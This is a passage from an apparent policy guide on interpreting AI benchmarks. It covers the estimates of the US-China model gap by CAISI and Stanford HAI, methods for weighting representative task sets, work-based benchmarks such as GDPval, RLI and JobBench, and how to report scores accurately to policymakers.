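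| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
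| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | IRT score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI built PortBench itself and has not released it. In each task, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them. Restricting access to the tasks guards against training on them, but it also keeps most outsiders from checking them.

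#### From nine scores to eight months

The IRT scores come from a wider fit covering 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI used the simplest formula and gave each domain equal weight, split equally among its benchmarks. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task.

Claude Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it should solve about 75% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek and should solve about 93% of them. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an earlier US model at DeepSeek's level and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before.

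An eight-month lag means that US models were at DeepSeek's present level eight months ago. DeepSeek could take more or less time than that to reach today's frontier, because its developers may move faster or slower than the US companies did.

Because the formula gives each model a single ability score, it also predicts that Opus 4.6 will beat DeepSeek on every benchmark. DeepSeek scored higher on four of the nine: FrontierScience and all three maths tests. Its leads are only 1 to 5 points and may be due to chance, since the maths tests have 30 to 58 problems each. But the results don't suggest that DeepSeek is eight months behind in maths.

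DeepSeek's technical report had suggested a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI says it committed to its overall set in advance and didn't choose benchmarks by their results. That is a good answer to a charge of cherry-picking, but it doesn't show whether the five domains are the right ones or deserve equal weight.

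#### Objections to the estimate

The most detailed criticism appeared in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Florian Brand, who wrote most of the criticism, argued that DeepSeek's low scores on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 explain the huge difference in IRT scores.

The published scores support this. In a plain average of the nine benchmarks using CAISI's weights, Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by 7.7 percentage points. The three benchmarks that Brand named contribute 7.8 points, and the other six together slightly favour DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 20 points, and the same three benchmarks contribute 17.8 of them. A plain average isn't the same as CAISI's fit, so these figures are only a rough check.

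That doesn't make the estimate wrong, because any sensible method would rely mainly on benchmarks where good models still differ. The maths tests are nearly saturated, and SWE-bench Verified has so many faulty tasks that its top scores are close to the ceiling. ARC-AGI-2's weight is easier to dispute. It is the only abstract reasoning test of the nine, so it counts for a fifth of the plain average, three times as much as any maths test. Without it, Opus 4.6's lead shrinks from 7.7 points to 5.3.

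Brand also objected to CAISI running only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek and using IRT to estimate the rest, and to its scoring ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official method. Another objection was that CAISI tested coding with a simple scaffold instead of products such as Claude Code, which companies train their models to use. CAISI used the same scaffold for every model, and it is unclear how better scaffolds would change the gap. Nathan Lambert, Brand's co-author, also finds the benchmarks imperfect but thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

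The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned CAISI's claim that the gap is widening, because the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady gap. The news site also said, without giving evidence, that CAISI probably has a political agenda. A government body's interest in the result is a reason to check its choices, and the published scores and weights allow some of that checking.

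CAISI does not appear to have replied publicly to either criticism, but it has since changed the domains it tests. Its earlier evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered four domains and did not include abstract reasoning. The DeepSeek evaluation added abstract reasoning, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) left it out again without explaining why. The July report placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and in cyber skills level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

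The eight-month figure from May and the six-month figure from July describe different models tested on different sets of benchmarks, so policymakers can't conclude from them that China was catching up.

Other estimates are similar to the eight-month one. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Brand and Lambert cite a gap of three to seven months on the same index since DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. These composites share many well-known benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

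### Stanford's 2.7% gap

In April 2026, weeks before CAISI's report, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* said that the performance gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top US model leading by 2.7%. The news site Caixin Global repeated the figure under the headline *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, the stronger model's expected share of the votes is

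1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.56

This is the IRT formula in different units, with the other model's rating in place of a task's difficulty. The formula predicts that voters who had to choose would prefer the US model to the Chinese one about 56% of the time.

Stanford HAI got its 2.7% by dividing the 39-point lead by 1,464. That percentage has no natural meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every Arena rating would change the lead to 8.4%, and adding 1,000 would change it to 1.6%, but the leading model's expected share of the vote would stay at 56%. Dividing CAISI's scores in the same way would give GPT-5.5 an equally meaningless 58% lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

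#### Why 2.7% and eight months can both be right

The two figures measure different things. Arena measures which answers people prefer on prompts they choose. If both models can answer most of those prompts well, the vote will be close even if one of them is much better at hard tasks. CAISI measures success on difficult tasks with checkable answers, and expresses the gap as the age of a comparable US model. The institutions also compared different Chinese models.

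The difference shrinks if we convert Arena's gap to months as well. According to Stanford HAI, the top US rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point lead is about five months of progress. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two ratings, but the gap that Stanford HAI called effectively closed could be more than half as long as the one CAISI reported.

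Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can privately test several versions of a model on Arena, and that a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

A ministry choosing a chatbot for a public information service could reasonably start with Arena, because the ministry wants answers that people like. A security minister who wants to know how soon a freely downloadable model could help attackers would learn more from CAISI's separate cyber score than from either headline figure. The benefits office would still have to test the models on claims.

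## Building a more representative set

A benefits office that wants to know how well a model would handle its cases can start with its own case log. Suppose 50% of last year's cases were simple updates such as a change of address, 30% were ordinary claims, 15% were claims with conflicting evidence and 5% were appeals. The office tests the model on 50 past cases drawn at random from each group. The model gets 98% of the updates right, 84% of the ordinary claims, 60% of the claims with conflicting evidence and 40% of the appeals.

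The plain average is 70.5%, but it treats appeals as if they were as common as changes of address. Weighting each group's score by its share of the workload gives 85.2%, a much better estimate of how much of a year's work the model would get right.

Statisticians call this method stratified sampling. In general,

estimated average over the target domain = *W*₁*m*₁ + *W*₂*m*₂ + …

where *W* is a group's share of the target domain and *m* is the model's average score on the tasks drawn from that group. Because the weights correct for it, the office can draw extra tasks from a small group that matters. Drawing 200 cases in proportion to the workload would have produced only 10 appeals, and the score on them would have had a margin of error of about 30 points. With 50 appeals the margin is about 14 points. The margin on the overall estimate is about 4 points in either design.

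### The procedure

Most analysts have to work with published benchmarks instead of a case log, but the steps are the same.

1. List the target domain, as in the coverage audit, and include work that no benchmark tests yet.

2. Divide the list into groups of similar tasks. A set of 200 tasks can support about ten groups. With forty, each group would have five tasks and its score would mean very little.

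3. Set each group's weight before seeing any scores, and publish the weights with a date. If the benefits office had moved 15 percentage points of weight from simple updates to appeals, its estimate would have fallen from 85.2% to 76.5%. An analyst who already knows the scores can choose weights that give a preferred answer, perhaps without noticing.

4. Draw at random within each group, first among the benchmarks and then among their tasks. An analyst who picks by hand will tend to pick the hard and famous ones again. If a task turns out not to run, replace it with another random draw from the same group.

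5. Record every candidate considered, its group, where it came from, and the reason for any rejection. "Models already solve it" and "we could not afford to run it" are both common reasons, but they push the average score in different directions. The record also makes it possible to correct the average later.

Two research teams have tried to sample real work on a large scale, and they went about it in opposite ways.

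### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, which leaves out farming, construction and transport. Within each sector, it selects the occupations with the highest total wages, as long as at least 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a combined total of about $3 trillion a year.

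Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220, or five for each occupation. Because every occupation has the same number of tasks, a plain average counts them all equally, however many people work in each. A labour ministry would need the scores for each occupation to weight them by employment.

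Experts from the same occupation graded the published tasks by comparing a model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. They made nine comparisons for each model on each task, each taking more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Agreement between graders averaged 71%, so on many tasks professionals differed about whose work was better.

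GDPval excludes physical work and any task that depends on talking to people, personal data, proprietary software or extensive unwritten know-how. An AI check also flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as five minutes' work, and the median published task takes an expert five hours. A claims officer spends much of the day on short jobs involving personal data, so GDPval misses much of what the benefits office does. Its tasks also come with their full context, which people at work often have to find for themselves. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length.

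Wang and colleagues found that the 220 published tasks cover 58.5% of the work activities in the US government's O\*NET database, more than any of the other 42 agent benchmarks they examined. But Patwardhan and colleagues, using a finer list, matched the same tasks to only 208 of 1,470 specific O\*NET tasks, or 14%.

A high score on GDPval does not necessarily mean a comparable saving in labour. GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times as fast as the experts. But if an expert checks each result and redoes the inadequate ones, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast, because checking takes an average of 109 minutes and the expert must redo 61% of the tasks.

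### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from the bottom up, starting with freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) took the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork and removed about twenty that did not suit a standardised test. They then hired 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. Fewer than half of the 550 samples passed the checks. Including some projects from other sources, the final set has 240 projects in 23 categories.

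In one project, the agent has to produce a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company from a recorded voice-over. In another, it has to redraw the floor plan of a flat and propose new bathrooms. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Three evaluators compare each AI-made result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as fulfilling the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects for which a majority says yes.

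Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but chance alone could produce that much agreement. The best agent at the time passed only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are stronger evidence. They reviewed every passing result and re-examined 50 random projects without finding a wrongly rejected one.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need a team or contact with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would "not provide much information". Dropping these categories is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the estimate of how much freelance work AI can do.

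The researchers also show that RLI's mix of work is closer to Upwork's than those of earlier benchmarks. To estimate Upwork's mix, they had an AI model classify the names of its categories and gave each category equal weight, so one with ten thousand jobs a year mattered as much as one with a hundred. They point out that the actual jobs lean more towards software than this estimate does.

### JobBench and what workers want to hand over

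*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) objects that benchmarks such as GDPval and RLI are built from work chosen for its economic value, without regard to what workers want. It started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. It covers 35 occupations with an average rating above 3 and high total wages, and its 130 tasks are built around duties that also scored above 3.

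Reporters, for example, most wanted help checking facts against source material. In the GDPval task that Li and colleagues use for comparison, the model edits a story from a ready-made packet of sources. In the JobBench task, it has to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance and work out which communities are at risk.

The tasks have an average of 36 yes-or-no criteria each, grouped into chains that follow an expert's reasoning. A chain earns marks only if the work meets every criterion in it, so a right answer reached by a wrong method earns no marks. The best of 36 combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the 65 harder tasks.

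Li and colleagues also ran several agents on each candidate task and kept the task only if the agents had together earned more than 90% of its chains. This filter removes faulty tasks, but it also removes any that were too hard for all the agents. It is the reverse of the filter used for Humanity's Last Exam, and it probably raises scores.

This method suits a ministry that wants to know where workers would welcome AI. A ministry worried about job losses also needs to test AI on the duties workers would rather keep, because employers may automate those anyway.

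### Why the scores differ so much

Scores on GDPval and RLI have risen quickly. The later GDPval figure in the table comes from Li and colleagues, who describe the benchmark as approaching saturation. The latest RLI figure comes from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), an industry analyst's article that credits the figure to Anthropic's published comparisons.

| Benchmark | Best score in the original paper | Latest best score | What counts as success |
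|---|---:|---:|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | Above 70% (May 2026) | Experts rate the work as good as a professional's, or better |
| RLI | 2.5% (Manus) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | A reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as the professional's |
| JobBench | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 45.9% (May 2026) | Share of the marks earned |

GDPval and RLI both compare a model's work with a paid professional's, but GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects on RLI.

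Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval tasks often end in a document, spreadsheet or slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. RLI has many projects in video, 3D design, architecture and audio, where an agent has to operate graphical programs and judge the result by looking or listening. Removing the writing categories made the difference larger.

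Project length matters less than one might expect. Models do worse on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on RLI does not fall as human working time rises. Models can fail at music transcription that a professional does quickly, yet they complete some coding projects in minutes that take a person hours.

The test set-up has also changed. In the original RLI tests, an agent spent an average of $2.34 on each project. By mid-2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor if needed, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate critic agent reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better set-ups as well as better models.

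Work that falls short on either benchmark may still be usable. When experts re-examined the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its results as bad or catastrophic, and most of the others as usable or even better than the professional's. If this holds for all its losses, less than a fifth of GPT-5's work was unfit for use. The same experiment could therefore support a headline figure of 39% or of more than 80%, depending on whether the figure measures how often GPT-5 matched an expert or how often its work was usable.

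None of these scores is the right measure of "real work" in general. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's composite index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Reweighting a set that already exists

An analyst who inherits an unbalanced set can often correct its average. If a benchmark had a one-in-ten chance of selection, each benchmark of that kind in the set stands for ten in the target domain, so it should count ten times. The analyst divides each score *s* by the benchmark's chance of selection *p*, adds up the results, and divides by the total of the weights:

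corrected average = Σ(*s* / *p*) / Σ(1 / *p*)

In the earlier example of a field with 100 benchmarks, a model averaged 70% over the whole field, but only 48.8% on the 34 benchmarks that the curator chose. The correction works as follows:

| Type | In the field | Chosen | Chance of selection | Weight of each | Total weight | Model's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 60 | 6 | 10% | 10 | 60 | 90% |
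| Hard | 40 | 28 | 70% | 1.43 | 40 | 40% |

The corrected average is (60 × 90 + 40 × 40) / 100 = 70%, the true figure for the field.

The correction makes the average less precise, because it now depends heavily on six benchmarks. If a broken tool caused the model to score 30% instead of 90% on one of them, the uncorrected average would fall by 1.8 points and the corrected one by 6. A common rule of thumb for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this rule, the 34 benchmarks give about as much precision as 15 equally weighted ones.

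Few curators choose by lottery, so an analyst usually has to estimate each group's chance of selection, *p*, by dividing the number of benchmarks chosen from the group by the number considered. This is the main reason to record rejected candidates, since an incomplete record leaves the correction incomplete. If the curator in the example had listed only 30 of the 60 easy benchmarks, the analyst would estimate their chance of selection as 20% instead of 10%, and the corrected average would be 61.4%.

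Reweighting also works only if the choice of benchmarks within each group had nothing to do with the scores. If the curator picked the six easy benchmarks on which models did worst, reweighting by group size will not reveal the bias. Choosing benchmarks at random within each group prevents this.

### What reweighting cannot recover

If the curator had chosen none of the easy benchmarks, their chance of selection would be zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero. The remaining hard benchmarks would average 40% under any weights. Because they make up 40% of the field, they would contribute 16 points to the true average. The missing 60% could contribute anywhere from 0 to 60 points, so the analyst could conclude only that the true average is between 16% and 76%.

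RLI's designers removed the whole content writing category, so no project in the set can stand in for it. Suppose the missing writing categories made up 10% of freelance work and Claude Fable 5.2 could complete 80% of those projects. Its score would rise from 41.3% to about 45%. But the 80% is a guess, and nothing in RLI could confirm it.

Some easy benchmarks have to stay in the set, even when every frontier model does well on them. One is not enough, because if the curator had kept only one of 60 easy benchmarks, it would make up 60% of the corrected average.

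### A set with three parts

A general-purpose set could have three parts, containing elementary tasks, typical tasks and the hardest tasks. The sizes below are suggestions for an organisation with a modest budget.

| Part | Example | Size | Attempts per task | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Elementary | Decide whether a letter arrived before a deadline | 300 questions | 4 | Share answered correctly every time |
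| Typical | Assess an ordinary claim and write to the claimant | 200 tasks | 1 | Average weighted by group |
| Hardest | Break into a well-defended network | 50 tasks | 10 | Share solved at least once |

The elementary part of the set measures reliability, which the benefits office asked about. Its questions should come from ordinary work, not from lists of surprising AI mistakes. Measuring an error rate below 0.1% would still require a larger test.

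For the typical part, an analyst can combine several sources. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 completed Upwork jobs chosen to be simple and well defined, including the kinds of writing that RLI left out. It includes only fixed-price jobs with a single payment stage, so it leaves out long or open-ended work. The researchers work for Upwork, which has a commercial interest in the results, but their plan to add new jobs regularly is worth copying.

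Organisations can also write tasks based on their own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this with regular jobs such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The leading models earned 65% of the marks. There were only 11 tasks, so the figure is weak evidence about other offices. A benefits office could build a similar set from its own files.

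The hardest part of the set is meant for the security minister. It should include tasks that no model can yet do, as long as experts have confirmed that each task has a solution.

### Keeping scores comparable over time

Tasks that never change will leak and saturate, but if they all change every year, nobody can tell whether the models improved or the tasks became easier. A compromise is to keep about half of each part as a fixed core and replace the other half regularly.

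When new tasks enter the set, the analyst should run some older models on them to link the new tasks to the old ones. Suppose last year's model solved 60% of the old rotating tasks but solves only 50% of the new ones, while this year's model solves 73% of the new ones. Comparing 60% with 73% would understate the progress, because the new tasks are harder. The older model's odds of success were 1.5 to 1 on the old tasks and 1 to 1 on the new ones. If the same ratio applies to this year's model, its odds of 2.7 to 1 on the new tasks correspond to about 4 to 1 on the old ones, so it would probably have solved about 80% of them.

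This calculation assumes that the new tasks are harder by the same factor for every model, as in item response theory. The analyst should check this by rerunning several older models promptly, before companies withdraw them. Errors in the links also build up. If each yearly link has an independent margin of error of 3 points, a comparison across four links has a margin of 6. The fixed core allows a direct comparison without the links.

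Comparing scores on the two halves can also reveal leaked questions. If a new model gains 15 points on the fixed core but only 3 on comparable fresh tasks, some of the core questions were probably in its training data.

### Places for little-known authors

A random draw from known benchmarks can't represent groups that none of them covers. An analyst could therefore reserve a fifth of the typical part, or 40 tasks, for those groups. A test of health advice in Luganda could then be included even if it had no citations, no famous laboratory behind it and no results from frontier models.

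Such a test still has to be sound. The analyst should first confirm that the code runs, then ask two people who know the subject to answer a random sample of questions without seeing the official answers or the author's name. Finding no errors in 60 official answers would rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, while finding none in 30 would rule out only a rate above 10%. The analyst should also run a strong and a weak model on the questions, because the test may be faulty if the weak model does better.

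Benchmarks often fail checks like these. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four. Small teams are the most likely to have incomplete documentation, so an analyst should ask them for the missing details before rejecting their work. The analyst should also apply the same checks to well-known benchmarks.

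### Costs, disputes, leaks and rare dangers

A broad set is expensive, mainly because people have to grade the work. The elementary part would cost only $48 for 1,200 answers of 1,000 tokens each, at the price of $40 per million output tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The typical and hardest parts involve agentic work, and with a budget of $50 per attempt, they could cost $10,000 and $25,000 respectively for each model. If three people graded each typical task, the grading would take about 114 hours of work at the pace of RLI's evaluators, or more than 600 at the pace of GDPval's.

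Automated grading is cheaper than human grading but can badly distort scores. On RLI, the Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. The judge had been accurate on average for the earlier models used to calibrate it, and it still ranked the newer models roughly in the right order. An analyst on a tight budget could grade everything automatically, have people grade a random fifth of the same work, and use the difference between the two sets of grades on that fifth to correct the overall score. The human check would have to be repeated for every new model.

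People will also disagree about the weights. Employment, wages and public need are all defensible bases, and each gives a different average. If the analyst publishes the score for every group, critics can apply their own weights and see whether the conclusion changes. In the benefits office's case, doubling the weight of appeals and reducing the weight of simple updates by the same amount would lower the estimate by only about 3 points.

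Leaks are harder to prevent in a broad set, because many contributors and graders see the tasks. RLI publishes 10 projects and keeps 230 private, and OpenAI has released only a sixth of GDPval. Publishing each rotating batch of tasks once it is retired would let outsiders check past results for errors.

The most serious objection to a broad set is that its average score could hide a dangerous ability. The proposed set has 550 tasks. If five of them tested whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and a new model solved all five when the previous one had solved none, that change would raise the plain average by less than one point. Each dangerous ability therefore needs its own group of tasks in the hardest part of the set, with a separate score and a threshold, fixed in advance, at which the analyst alerts the minister.

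Separate scores don't solve the problem of limited resources, because time spent grading letters to claimants can't be spent testing for weapons knowledge. A security institute with a small staff has good reason to keep its narrow, difficult set and leave testing on typical and elementary tasks to a labour ministry or a statistics office.

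## Reporting the results to a policymaker

Even if an analyst chooses a good benchmark set and scores it correctly, the policymaker will probably see only a chart and a few sentences. The technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, also the source of the 2.7% figure for the gap between US and Chinese models, shows what can go wrong at this stage. It is fairly candid about the limits of benchmarks, and readers can check its summary sentences against its charts.

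### Eleven benchmarks on a human scale

The chapter's main chart follows 11 benchmarks between 2012 and 2025:

- images: ImageNet (recognising objects) and VQA (questions about pictures)
- language and knowledge: SuperGLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and MMLU
- maths and science: MATH, AIME and GPQA Diamond
- text and images together: MMMU
- agentic work: OSWorld (using a computer) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software)

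Only two of the chart's 11 benchmarks are agentic, and several of the others saturated long ago. Keeping the saturated ones makes sense in a chart of long-term progress. Stanford HAI describes the 11 as tasks that "can be structurally evaluated" and warns that they may not capture everything AI needs for real use. For example, every line on the chart ends near or above the human level, but none of them covers robotics, where the chapter reports elsewhere that AI is far behind people.

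Stanford HAI divides each year's best score by a human score to fit such different tests on one axis. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scored 93% and human experts 81.2%, which puts the model at about 115% of the human baseline. The result depends on which people took the test and which questions they answered. On the full GPQA set, experts got only 65% right. The best model can also differ between benchmarks, so the scores on the chart may not all belong to one model.

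Scaled scores are easy to mistake for raw ones. Stanford HAI writes that on SWE-bench Verified, "performance rose from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025". Those are scaled scores, but the sentence sounds as if models now fix nearly every bug. The same chapter later gives the best raw score as 76.8% as of February 2026, so the best model still failed almost one task in four.

Both figures can be right if the first is a percentage of the human score, but the chapter doesn't state that score. If 76.8% is 95% to 100% of the human score, people solve about 77% to 81% of the tasks. A policymaker would also need to know that the benchmark has faulty tests, which can lower even a perfect model's score.

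Stanford HAI discusses saturation, leaked questions and the lack of tests in which people and AI work together. It also notes that some models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported. Yet it "assumes that company-reported results are accurate", but says so only in the body of the chapter, not in the highlights at the front. The scores are from early 2026 or earlier, so anyone quoting them now should give the date.

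### Five descriptions of one computer-use score

OSWorld has 369 tasks that involve desktop programs, websites and files. The best agent in the chapter completed 66.3% of them, up from roughly 12% earlier, and computer science students completed 72.35%. An analyst could accurately describe the result in several ways:

| Description | Figure |
|---|---:|
| Tasks the agent failed | 34%, or about one in three |
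| Gap between the agent and the students | 6 points |
| The agent's score as a share of the students' | 92% |
| The agent's failures compared with the students' | 22% more |
| The agent's score compared with the earlier one | 5.5 times as high |

Stanford HAI's highlights use the first two in the same paragraph. "One in three" makes the agent sound unfit for use, but the students also failed 28% of the tasks. "Within six points of people" makes it sound nearly ready for office work, although neither the agent nor the students were nearly reliable enough for that. The students took a median of about two minutes per task, so the score is weak evidence of how the agent would do on longer work.

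It is better to give both raw scores and say who the human test-takers were: "On 369 short computer tasks, the best agent succeeded 66% of the time and computer science students 72%." The reader can work out the other figures from these two. With 369 tasks, the agent's score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so an analyst shouldn't make much of whether the gap is four points or eight.

In the chapter's overview, Stanford HAI also applies the OSWorld failure rate to AI agents in general, writing, without naming a benchmark, that they "still fail roughly one in three attempts". Across the chapter's six agent benchmarks, the best agents' failure rates range from 7% on Cybench's hacking challenges to 36% on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The average is 26%, or about one in four.

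These figures don't show the benefits office how an agent fails. An agent that saves the wrong bank details could leave a claimant without money, which is more serious than stopping to ask for help. An analyst who has the logs should read a sample of the failures and report how many would have caused harm.

### An olympiad medal and a clock face

Another highlight is that AI models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time. Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad. On ClockBench, which has 720 questions about pictures of clocks, the best model scored 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. (The figure for the model is 50.6% elsewhere in the chapter.) When models were wrong, they were typically off by one to three hours, while people were off by three minutes.

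The best clock reader was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the two halves of the sentence describe models from different companies. The contrast is probably still fair, since no Google model on the ClockBench chart beat GPT-5.4. Stanford HAI uses the contrast to illustrate "jagged intelligence", the idea that AI can be excellent at tasks people find hard and poor at tasks they find easy.

But the same chapter also supports almost the opposite story. On MMMU, which asks college-level questions about diagrams and charts, the best model scored 88.2% and the best human expert 88.6%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best model solved 31.3% of the problems. An author could write that AI reads diagrams as well as an expert but fails two-thirds of its maths problems. The chapter's nearly 40 benchmarks make about 700 possible pairs, so an author who wants a striking contrast will find one.

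A single pair can show that a weakness exists, but not how common such weaknesses are. For that, an analyst can list every benchmark that has both a model score and a human one. Eight in the chapter have raw scores for both:

| Benchmark | Best model | People | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.0% | 81.2% | +11.8 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 57.7% | 53.7% | +4.0 |
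| MMMU | 88.2% | 88.6% | −0.4 |
| WebArena (using websites) | 74.3% | 78.2% | −3.9 |
| OSWorld | 66.3% | 72.4% | −6.1 |
| Video-MMMU (learning from videos) | 66.0% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| GAIA (multi-step questions for assistants) | 74.5% | 92.0% | −17.5 |
| ClockBench | 50.6% | 90.1% | −39.5 |

The median difference is 5 points in people's favour, and the gap on ClockBench is more than twice the next largest. The table is only a rough guide, because the scores are from 2025 and early 2026 and the human scores come from groups as different as students and the best available expert. It still gives a minister a better idea of the overall picture than the ClockBench result alone.

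### Two sentences that need rewriting

Stanford HAI writes in the highlights that "robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks". The figure matches the result of a 2025 competition on the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, in which the best team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks. The tasks came from surveys of what people want robots to do at home, but the homes were simulated.

Stanford HAI then contrasts the 12% with 89.4% on RLBench, which it describes as a simulation, and concludes that the gap between laboratories and real homes is wide. That may be true, but both scores come from simulations. BEHAVIOR-1K's tasks are much longer, which probably explains much of the difference.

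The other sentence is about faulty questions. Stanford HAI reports "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations", with GSM8K the worst of nine benchmarks. These results come from a study that used patterns in models' answers to flag suspicious questions for experts to review. The axis of Stanford HAI's chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be invalid. A reader can infer little from that share about the other questions in a benchmark.

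The numbers on the chart also look like counts, not percentages. Any whole number of questions out of 50 is an even-numbered percentage, but the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. If 42 of the 50 suspicious GSM8K questions were invalid, the share would be 84%, the highest precision Stanford HAI gives for the method. When Vendrow and colleagues cleaned a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26, or about 9%.

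| Published wording | More accurate wording |
|---|---|
| "Robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks" | In a 2025 competition set in simulated homes, the best team's robot software fully completed 12% of household tasks. |
| "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations" | In nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions that a statistical method picked out as suspicious were invalid. The share among all questions is probably much lower. |

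The new versions are longer and less striking. Both restore words that describe what the researchers tested, and an editor short of space could easily cut them again. An analyst should mark such words as essential before giving a draft to a press office.

### How much a score can support

A sentence can describe a test accurately and still draw too broad a conclusion from it. Stanford HAI's guide to validating claims about AI uses GPQA as its main example. The full benchmark has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and developers have presented high scores on it as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". The guide considers three claims:

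1. Models can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. GPQA mostly supports this, since experts chose the questions and the format resembles real exams.
2. Models can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. This needs more evidence, because GPQA has no medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions.
3. Models have a general ability to reason. GPQA largely fails to support this.

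The third claim depends on construct validity, because nobody can measure reasoning directly. A model might do well on GPQA by reasoning, by remembering a lot of chemistry, or by spotting clues in the answer options. To show that the benchmark measures reasoning, researchers would have to find that models with high GPQA scores also do well on other reasoning tests, such as logic puzzles, and that GPQA scores don't simply follow scores on memory tests.

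Many benchmarks can't be put to this test because they don't clearly define what they are meant to measure. About half of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed lacked a clear definition, according to Transformer's *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the same audit and puts the figure at more than half if contested definitions are included.

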